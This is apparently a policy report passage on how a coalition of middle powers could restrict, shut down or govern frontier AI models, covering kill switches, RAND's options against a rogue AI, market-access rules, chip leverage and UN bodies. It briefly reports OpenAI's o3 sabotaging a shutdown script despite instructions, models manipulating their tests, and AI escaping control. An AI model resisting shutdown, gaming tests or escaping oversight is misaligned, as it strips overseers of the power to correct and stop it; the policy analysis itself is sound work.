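Copies of a model survive even when the developer objects. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take the weights down, but people kept sharing them directly between computers.

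A coalition could still make such a model harder to use. It could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to remove the files, order cloud companies on its soil to stop running the model, and keep products based on it off the market. These steps would have some effect on the largest models, because running them at full quality takes a server with about eight of the best chips. The steps would stop many casual users, but a criminal group could rent a server outside the coalition or use a compressed version that runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of ability.

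The EU's power to recall a model is weakest once the weights are public. The Commission could tell the developer to stop distributing them, and the developer could publish a safer version, but a person who wanted the dangerous ability would keep the old one. The coalition would then reduce the risk more by repairing the software flaws the model can find, or by screening orders for the genetic material an attacker would need, than by trying to track down copies.

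### An American model in a data centre on coalition soil

Suppose an American company runs its model in a Finnish data center, and a copy there starts attacking other computers. Finnish authorities would have physical power over the data center that they wouldn't have over one in Texas. With a suitable law and a court order, they could tell the staff to stop the model, and cut off the electricity if the staff refused.

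Shutting down the site in Finland would stop the copies running there, possibly within minutes. If the company has the same weights in Virginia, it could move its customers there almost as fast, and few of them would notice. So the shutdown would work well if the harm came from the copies in Finland, or if the site was training a new model that existed nowhere else, but it would do little about an ability that the model has wherever it runs.

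The Finnish site would be more valuable for evidence. In the hospital example, investigators could not find out whose model the agent was using because the records were abroad. Here, they could order the operator to preserve its logs before anyone switched off the power. Draft EU procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

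The AI Act less clearly covers a model that the company runs in Finland only for its own work. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model inside a company's own system can count as being on the market, and the exception for purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk. But the company could argue that it was still doing research, which the Act exempts before a model reaches the market. A Finnish law on dangerous computer operations would avoid that argument.

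A shutdown in Finland could also cut off customers in other countries, including the United States. The US government would hear about it quickly and might retaliate, so Finland would be wise to warn Washington first unless even a few minutes' delay would matter.

### Brakes agreed in advance

Governments could act faster in all three cases if they and the developers had already agreed who would stop what. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend a circuit breaker, which trips when a model is about to produce a dangerous output, such as the missing step in a chemical attack, and a kill switch, which pauses or shuts down the whole system. They also want companies to prepare synchronised shutdowns that begin when a model crosses a "red line" agreed in advance, and governments to have emergency powers with defined triggers, including the power to impose temporary restrictions.

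The circuit breaker in the cited research is a way of training the model. It works while the developer controls the model, but someone who downloads the weights can try to train it away. A kill switch would have to be outside the model's reach to be reliable, because the model may interfere with it. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in seven of 100 runs, despite being told to allow itself to be shut down.

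The June directive exposed a more ordinary fault, which was that Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreigners. A company that could restrict a model by country, customer and function would have more choices in an emergency. A coalition could ask companies for such controls now and practise using them, for example by having a company suspend a test service in Singapore and timing how long it took.

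Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed a brake for the two leading states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Wagman thinks they should not try to negotiate how fast AI may develop. They should agree on early warning signs, and slow or pause specified work when those signs show a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards can keep up. The signs could include:

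- a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- methods of development that make autonomous systems harder for people to observe

The pause would come before the dangerous ability existed. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments would rather comply.

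Setting the thresholds would be difficult. Wagman notes that Dario Amodei was already pointing to faster AI-assisted AI development in September 2026, so a loosely worded first sign might have started a pause at once. Developers' compute use also grows quickly in normal times, so an "unusual" increase would be hard to define.

A coalition without the leading states could not operate this brake. It could see large changes in computing capacity from outside and test released models for dangerous abilities, but the other signs appear mainly inside the laboratories. It could still use the visible signs to trigger its own preparations. For example, if a released model scored above an agreed threshold for finding software flaws, every member could repair its hospitals' systems and check that their backups worked.

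Wagman's model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, sends experts to assess countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Wagman argues in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026) that a deal between the United States and China would be essential but not enough, and that a group such as the G20 should steadily increase the consequences of non-compliance. The comparison is less encouraging for a coalition without the United States. Banks take the FATF's lists seriously partly because they need access to dollars, and the coalition has nothing equivalent in AI.

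### When an AI is already beyond control

Planned shutdown measures might fail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Only preparation can help with the second kind, by reducing the number of systems that an AI could attack.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

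The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how well this would work on equipment inside buildings, and the pulse could destroy power grids that people need to survive. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

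Another option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. American organisations run much of its top-level address directory, but a capable AI might not need it. Cutting the physical connections would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. People would then have to organise the rest of their response without the internet.

The last option is to release other AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative. A program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control.

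Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan with partners before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. If the United States cannot reliably shut down a model worldwide, its absence is not the only reason a coalition cannot. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that they would probably be better when the targets are known. Each coalition member can prepare such measures on its own territory.

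Theft of a model would undermine even a good local plan, because the stolen copy can run where no member has authority. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that governments protect model weights better.

### The risks of a shutdown power

Hospitals and companies may depend on a service that a government wants to stop. After ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the software site GitHub fell by about half for two working days. It then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass the block rose. If a hospital relied on a model to sort urgent cases, losing it for two days could seriously harm patients.

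Backup suppliers are the most practical answer. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function, and governments could require the same of hospitals and power companies. The backup has to be a different model, because a second company selling the same one would have to stop as well. It can be weaker, such as one from Mistral or Cohere, if it is good enough for the essential work. Foreign customers of American companies need a backup in any case, as the June suspension showed.

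A government can also restrict a model in stages:

1. The developer stops accepting new customers and limits what the model's agents can do without a person's approval.
2. It turns off the dangerous function, such as searching for software flaws.
3. It suspends everyone except essential users such as hospitals, under closer monitoring.
4. It suspends the model completely.

Stages and backups also make a threat more believable. If Germany threatened to cut off a model that all its hospitals used, the developer could reasonably expect Germany to back down. Barring new customers would do Germany much less harm, so the developer has more reason to take that threat seriously. But in a fast-moving emergency, a government may have to go straight to the last stage, and the developer should know in advance what evidence would justify that.

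False alarms are harder to deal with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American officials found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Waiting for certainty may make a government act too late, but if it acts on every warning, companies will soon ignore it.

A hypothetical example shows how sure a government needs to be that an alarm is real before it blocks a model. Suppose a disaster would cost a country 50 billion euros and blocking the model costs it 200 million euros a day. The block is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss the block would prevent, is greater than the cost of the block.

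| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it would prevent | Smallest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block for one day, danger from users at home | €200 million | 50% | 0.8% |
| Limit agents for one day, danger from users at home | €20 million | 25% | 0.16% |
| Block for 30 days, danger from users at home | €6 billion | 50% | 24% |
| Block for one day, danger from users abroad | €200 million | 5% | 8% |

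A short or limited restriction on a model can make sense on weak evidence, but a long one needs much better evidence. If the attackers are abroad, blocking the model at home prevents less of the harm, so a government needs to be ten times as sure before it acts. A coalition dealing with a state that has not joined will often face attackers abroad, so it would usually do better to protect its networks first and block the model later.

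A government can also abuse a shutdown power. It could cut off a service that helps protesters organise, or block an American company to help a local competitor. The records of two signatories of the Call make this a real concern. Kazakhstan shut off the internet for days during protests in January 2022, and Türkiye blocked Wikipedia from 2017 to 2020.

Wilkinson and colleagues want courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency rules to limit emergency powers. An order could also lapse after three days unless a judge renewed it, and the government could be required to publish its evidence once it was safe to do so. Such rules would do little in a country whose judges rarely rule against the government. The coalition should therefore not let one member's order bind the others automatically. Each member could examine the evidence and decide for itself, which would take longer but would keep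 a politically motivated block from spreading from one country to thirty.

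## Bringing in an absent state or its companies

A coalition that can't shut down a model in Texas can still try to change what the developer or the US government will accept. It can set conditions for selling AI in its markets, withhold machines and parts that chipmakers need, or restrict trade with countries that stay outside. It can also prepare for a disaster that changes the minds of the US and Chinese governments. Sales conditions are the easiest to use against an unwilling government, because a company can meet them even if its government hasn't signed an agreement.

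### Safety rules as the price of market access

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed that middle powers open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety rules. The rules would include independent audits and mandatory testing before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU countries as possible members of the group and want them to agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, calls this approach "demand-side governance", because a country with a large market can use it without building frontier models.

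One country's market is rarely large enough to bring in an absent state or its companies. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that in June an AI policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. A shared rule also costs a company less than thirty separate ones, because the company can pass one set of tests for all member countries.

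A company will accept the rules if leaving the market would lose it more profit than complying would cost. Figures from Anthropic's filing for its share offering allow a rough estimate of that lost profit. The company's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion in April to June 2026 alone, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. About a third of the 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

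| Step | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue at the April–June pace | $46.4 billion |
| Revenue from outside the United States, if the share is still a third | $15.5 billion |
| Revenue from the coalition, if it supplies half of that | $7.7 billion |
| What Anthropic keeps after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | $5.1 billion |

The coalition's half is a guess, and probably too high for a coalition without Japan, India or Britain. On these figures, Anthropic would have good reason to accept tests and audits even if they cost $500 million a year. A rule that held back its models everywhere would cost far more. The coalition supplies a sixth of the company's revenue, so Anthropic would do better to leave the coalition's market if a rule reduced its worldwide revenue by more than that. A coalition can therefore probably use market access to get testing, audits and incident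 reports, but not a long pause in development.

For now, leaving might cost Anthropic much less than $5.1 billion. The filing describes more customer demand than the company has computing power to serve, so if it left Germany it could sell the freed capacity to customers waiting elsewhere. That may change as new data centres open. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of additional capacity, and that five of its largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its current revenue. Bills that large would make it harder for the company to give up a market.

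OpenAI also has a large European audience. It reported that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. Many of them pay nothing, so the number overstates the income OpenAI would lose without them, but not the users it would lose to a competitor.

### Companies that leave and governments that retaliate

Two American companies responded differently to Canada's Online News Act of 2023, which required large platforms to pay news publishers. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, while Google agreed in November to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Both decisions fit the condition about revenue and cost, because news mattered little to Meta's business but Google's search engine would be worse without it.

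AI companies have more often delayed a product than withdrawn it. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about eighteen months after its American launch, and blamed European regulation for the wait. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go.

If an American company did leave, its customers could switch to other models. A Mozilla report in September 2026 put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Governments therefore have less to fear from a company's threat to leave. But a rule meant to improve safety could push hospitals and banks towards Chinese open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, unless the coalition applied the same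 tests to any company that hosts or sells them.

Retaliation by the US government is a greater danger than withdrawal by a company. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In December the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain while seeking trade concessions. ECFR's *Capability club* cites American pressure on Britain as evidence that a special relationship is no protection. Also in December, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral among them.

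The EU has resisted American pressure more than Canada has. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's platform X 120 million euros despite American threats. One likely reason is that about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's. A coalition would be wise to have the members least dependent on American trade enforce the rules first, and to agree in advance how the others will share the cost of any tariffs.

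Anton Leicht thinks this kind of rule gets weaker each time governments use it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that the EU's data-protection law succeeded because officials built it up quietly, before politicians or foreign governments paid much attention. The US government now watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies, and developers can ask it for help when they find a rule too burdensome. Leicht thinks the safety part of the EU's code of practice is well made, but doubts that the EU would enforce it once enforcement became costly.

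The EU's record so far is inconclusive, because the main step it has taken under the AI Act is to request information, which places little burden on a developer. Most other middle powers could not yet enforce a condition on market access. Schwab and colleagues found that almost no body that evaluates AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied has the power to act on its results. Under LaForge and Orr's plan, most member countries would therefore need new laws before an evaluator could keep a model off the market.

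### Withholding chips and chipmaking equipment

A few middle powers could pressure the United States by withholding the chips, machines and materials its AI industry depends on, but the United States also has leverage over each supplier.

| Supplier | What its companies provide | What the United States could use in return |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the finest circuits | Light sources for those machines, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego |
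| Taiwan | TSMC's factories for the most advanced processors | American machines and design software, orders from American customers, and weapons for Taiwan's defence |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, from SK Hynix and Samsung | American machines, a rival memory maker (Micron) and a military alliance |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use, and many of their wafers | Access to American processors and customers, and a military alliance |

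American law applies to many of these companies through the foreign direct product rule, under which the US government claims the right to license products made abroad with certain American technology. In May 2020 it applied the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December 2024 it extended the rule to more chipmaking machines, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls.

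The rule can block ASML's sales but can't force ASML to sell, so the Dutch government could ban exports of its machines to Intel's factories in Arizona, and American export law would not overrule the ban. But the US government could then block exports of the San Diego light sources, and ASML could not finish its best machines for any customer. Brookings lists other likely American responses to an independent effort by middle powers, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and tariffs on semiconductors.

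The countries applying the pressure would probably suffer before American AI companies did. If ASML stopped deliveries, its sales would fall at once, and many of the factories waiting for its machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. Machines already installed would keep making chips and data centres in Tennessee would keep running, so OpenAI might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Stopping deliveries of memory chips would work faster, because every AI processor needs them, but SK Hynix would lose its best customers and Micron would gain some of them. Leicht calls using such leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks governments might try it if AI had already damaged their economies badly enough.

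The Netherlands experienced this on a small scale in 2025. On 30 September it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers in Europe warned of stoppages, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

A supplier can also lose its position by using it as leverage. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

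China provides the best evidence that such pressure can work. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within three weeks the United States agreed to suspend a new export-control rule for a year, and China suspended its own controls in return. But China does not depend on American troops, and it could withstand a long trade war better than the Netherlands or Taiwan.

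The coalition has already used most of this leverage against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. Members could offer to relax export controls if China accepted inspections, but the United States would object strongly, and the machines would help China build more of the AI that worries the coalition.

Forethought, a research group, describes a trade in which middle powers would keep supplying chips and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI. The middle powers could also ask for test results and incident reports as part of the deal. But a country with superintelligent AI might no longer need its suppliers and could break the deal. Forethought suggests a switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States did so, but no US government is likely to accept that.

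MIRI is more confident about chip controls, but it assumes the United States and China will join early. If those two and their close allies acted together, an outsider could hardly make the best AI chips, and its existing ones would gradually wear out. Without the United States, the coalition would be trying to withhold chips from the country that designs them.

### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

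The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of trade measures that brought countries into an environmental treaty. Members had to cut their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 restricted trade with non-members in steps:

1. From 1990 members could not import the main chemicals from non-members.
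2. From 1993 they could not export those chemicals to non-members.
3. Also from 1993, most members stopped importing certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
4. Members considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards that factories had cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

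A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the same limits. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it lacked diplomatic recognition, but it cut its use of the chemicals, partly to protect its exports.

The restrictions were credible because members had a reason to enforce them. Otherwise, CFC production could have moved to non-members. Scott Barrett, whose model of treaties predicts widespread free-riding, thinks that once enough countries had joined, the trade measures made each remaining country lose more by staying out than by complying.

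Besides applying trade pressure, the protocol's members offered money and extra time. China and India refused to join until richer members promised to help pay for substitutes. In June 1990 members set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to make most of their cuts. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

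An AI coalition without the United States would start from a much weaker position than the Montreal Protocol did. The United States and the European Community made most of the world's CFCs, and both joined the protocol at the beginning, so outsiders needed the members' markets more than members needed theirs. The strongest AI products come from the United States, which would be outside the coalition.

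A coalition would also need to be able to identify what it was restricting. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an AI model was used to design it. The coalition could block a chatbot or refuse to let hospitals buy a product built on an unapproved model, but it could not reliably stop imports of software, medicines or cars that foreign companies had developed using such a model. The Montreal negotiators could not solve a similar problem with circuit boards.

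Members of the Montreal Protocol could give up CFCs without giving up refrigeration because chemical companies were already developing replacements in the late 1980s. An AI coalition could replace American models with Mistral's or Cohere's for some uses, but its programmers and scientists would have to accept weaker tools. The coalition would also need something to offer newcomers. MIRI suggests access to members' computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries. A coalition with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity could offer little access to clusters, but it could afford to train evaluators in Kenya, for example.

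### The Conjecture and ControlAI plan

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed a much more forceful version of trade pressure for middle powers. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is a reliable system for controlling it. Their plan has five stages:

1. **Forming the coalition.** Countries sign, but the agreement does not take effect until members have at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.
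2. **Restricting trade.** Members limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. **Punishing dangerous research.** As an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and act together.
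4. **Claiming self-defence.** Members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which in extreme cases would let them use force.
5. **Bringing in the superpowers.** As the coalition grows, staying outside costs more. One superpower joins to gain an advantage over the other, and the last one outside eventually follows.

The agreement would then lead to a verification system with registered chips and inspections, like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

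The starting threshold sensibly keeps the coalition from acting while it is weak, but its population requirement is hard to meet. The first 20 countries to sign the Call produce about 15 per cent of world output and have about 6 per cent of the world's people. Counting the whole EU raises those shares to roughly 25 and 9 per cent. India alone has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, so in practice the plan needs either India or several countries the size of Brazil and Indonesia.

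The later stages would be far more costly than anything the Montreal Protocol required. Complete isolation would put at risk all EU goods exports to the United States, which were worth about 530 billion euros in 2024. The self-defence stage has little support in existing law, because the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack on any usual reading. None of the first signatories of the Call has nuclear weapons of its own, and eleven of them rely on an alliance with the United States for their defence.

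Leicht thinks the plan is honest about how much force middle powers would need to stop frontier development. But he thinks it offers "great rewards for defection" and has "no off-ramps". The members with the most leverage would get the best offers to leave. If the Netherlands joined an embargo, the US government could promise it tariff-free trade and unlimited access to AI in return for leaving. If it accepted, the coalition would lose its control over chipmaking machines, and the remaining members would bear the same burden with less chance of success.

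One of the plan's supporters acknowledged in an online discussion that the first version did not address American pressure on individual members. The suggested remedy was heavy penalties for leaving, combined with leaders who really believe that superintelligence threatens their countries' survival. Severe penalties might hold a coalition together once it existed, but they would discourage governments from joining.

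Governments sometimes bear high costs together. The EU has renewed its main sanctions on Russia every six months since 2022, even though each renewal requires unanimity. This is some evidence against Leicht, but the United States helped design those sanctions, and the EU's goods trade with the United States is more than three times its prewar goods trade with Russia.

The more serious defect is that the plan leaves no room for compromise. Under the plan, a superpower would have to stop research it considers vital, so an embargo could end only when one side gave in. According to the plan, a government that believes superintelligence is close may also accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The coalition would then have to retreat or consider force. A narrower demand would make compromise possible. Members could, for example, lift restrictions on any state that let independent evaluators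 test its models, much as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-members that met its limits.

Leicht thinks even proposing such plans does harm. American supporters of AI safety are already accused of wanting to import European regulation, and talk of sanctions makes that accusation more believable. He wants middle powers to spend their money and political capital on defences against misuse, on protecting workers' incomes and on stronger national AI strategies. He allows that they could influence frontier development later, once they are economically stronger.

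His argument is persuasive against embargoes but less so against modest conditions on sales. Hospitals have their own reasons to want tested products, so a government that requires testing is pursuing its national interest as well as a global one. The companies' leaders have themselves asked for common tests, which makes it harder to present such tests as a foreign attack on American industry.

### Waiting for a disaster

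In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the deadlock may end only after an AI disaster. In their view, the United States has no reason to accept limits in a treaty that it could set at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training methods. A disaster could make doing nothing worse than cooperating. It would also concentrate authority and weaken the people who normally block decisions, though only until public attention moved on.

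Wilkinson and colleagues examine three earlier crises, including the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed and credit froze in many countries at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Leaders made the G20 the main forum for economic coordination and replaced an existing body with the stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators then agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to shared harm, a clear diagnosis and existing institutions. They add that poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

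WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts in England and cost the health service £92 million. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the software checked. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international governance, which the paper attributes to the lack of any institution with authority over such incidents.

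COVID-19 led to much less cooperation than its scale might suggest. Estimates of excess deaths run from about 19 million to 36 million, yet governments closed borders, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. Countries have since adopted a pandemic agreement, but Wilkinson and colleagues consider its most important provisions missing or non-binding.

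They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, technical experts have authority in the field, and institutions for cooperation already exist. COVID-19 is a useful case because it shows that even an enormous disaster may not be enough to produce such rules. But all three cases began with a crisis, so they can't show that a crisis is necessary.

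| | Lasting international rules followed | Few or none followed |
|---|---|---|
| After a disaster | Financial crisis | WannaCry, COVID-19 |
| Without a disaster | Antarctic Treaty (1959), Kigali Amendment (2016) | AI agreements up to early 2026 |

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Antarctic Treaty during the Cold War, without any catastrophe in Antarctica. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals, to show the value of preparing a text early. The amendment also shows that the United States, China and India can agree to binding limits without a sudden disaster. A proper test of the claim would start with a list of disasters and a list of agreements, both chosen before anyone checked whether the two were correlated.

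Choosing cases after the event also makes the four conditions look more certain than they are. The paper describes the financial crisis as harming all major economies alike, but China's economy grew by about 9 per cent in 2009 while America's shrank, and no large Canadian bank failed. COVID-19 hit every major power, yet the paper puts it among the failures. With three cases and four conditions, many other explanations would fit equally well, such as banking regulators having already worked together for decades.

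Some of the reforms also began earlier. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, the year before WannaCry, and governments agreed on the main UN norms for cyberspace in 2015. This is better evidence for the paper's advice to build institutions early than for the idea that crises create them.

It is still reasonable to make the more modest claim that a disaster can open an opportunity and that prepared governments will make better use of it. The intrusions of 2026 may be a small example, since the Call and the US-China incident channel both followed within months. Neither is strong, and a larger shock might produce something stronger. But the two leading states might also blame each other for it, especially if an American agent had damaged a Chinese power grid. Governments could learn nothing from a disaster that nobody recovers from.

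Besides the shutdown controls and emergency powers described above, the paper recommends several preparations:

- **Draft treaties.** Governments would settle the scope and main duties now, in separate modules that they could match to the crisis. An agreement on AI-assisted biological weapons could then go ahead without one on military AI. Existing bodies would enforce it where possible.
- **Technical response teams.** The international network of AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises, with experts ready to work across borders.
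- **Joint investigations.** Allied governments would share evidence about the cause and publish a common finding, so that rumours had less time to spread.
- **Exercises.** Ministers, companies and technical experts would practise decisions together, including how to explain an incident to the public.
- **Help for poorer countries.** Regional centres would give them laboratories and specialists, so that richer states did not write all the rules again.

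A coalition could start on every item without either leading state, but Washington or Beijing might reject a draft that its members wrote alone. American and Chinese scientists, who already meet informally on AI safety, could point out unworkable clauses before a crisis. The G20 may be a useful place to present the results, since both states belong to it. Britain holds its presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI a central subject, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

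## A forum for AI governance at the United Nations

The United States and China already belong to the United Nations, so other states can put a proposal to them there without first persuading either to join a new organization. But a "UN forum" on AI could mean any of four bodies, and a leading state can block some of them much more easily than others.

### Four bodies that a UN forum could be

| Body | How governments create it | Votes needed | Who can block it | Who pays |
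|---|---|---|---|---|
| A place to talk | A General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting | No single state | The UN's regular budget and donors |
| A scientific panel | A resolution, then a vote on its members | A majority of those voting | No single state | The UN's regular budget and donors |
| An agency that sets standards and verifies | Usually a treaty | The consent of each state that joins | Any state, for its own territory | The agency's members |
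| The Security Council | It already exists | Nine of 15, with no veto | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France | The UN's regular budget |

Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and abstentions don't count as votes. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, such as the budget and recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for others. A majority can set up a conference or panel over US opposition, but it can't make the US government attend or make American companies hand over data.

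The Assembly could also create an agency by resolution, as it created the UN Environment Programme in 1972. The agency could publish standards, but its inspectors would need permission from each country they visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets that permission through agreements with individual states, and its founding statute is a treaty. The statute took effect in 1957 after 18 states had ratified it, which had to include at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The IAEA's regular budget is now more than €400 million a year, and the United States is supposed to pay about a quarter of it.

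Only the Security Council can bind an absent state, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. The veto doesn't apply to procedural questions such as the agenda, so no single permanent member could have blocked the September session on AI safety.

### The resolution of August 2025

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution setting up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It adopted the resolution without a vote, which means that the United States did not ask for one. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, had proposed a dialogue and a panel. It also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

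The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. The Panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It summarises existing research in one report a year, adds briefs when it sees a need, and may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York.

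By February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the 40 experts, the US position had hardened. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian expert's links with a state-owned bank. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as the Inquirer reported. The remaining 72 members did not vote.

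The defeat did not keep Americans off the Panel. Two of its members are from the United States and two are from China.

The US government can do more damage by withholding money. Its share of the UN's regular budget is 22 per cent, and it was about $2 billion behind on its payments in early 2026. A state loses its Assembly vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions, but that does not bring in the missing money. In the resolution, the Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new funds. It told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and asked governments, companies and foundations for voluntary contributions. The Panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

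### What the Panel has published

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It found that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some don't. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must decide before they have good evidence or risk acting too late. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

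The report's figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power match Miailhe's estimate but cover only the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Miailhe was therefore probably describing the biggest known machines rather than all AI chips. The true shares may differ because companies and governments do not disclose every cluster.

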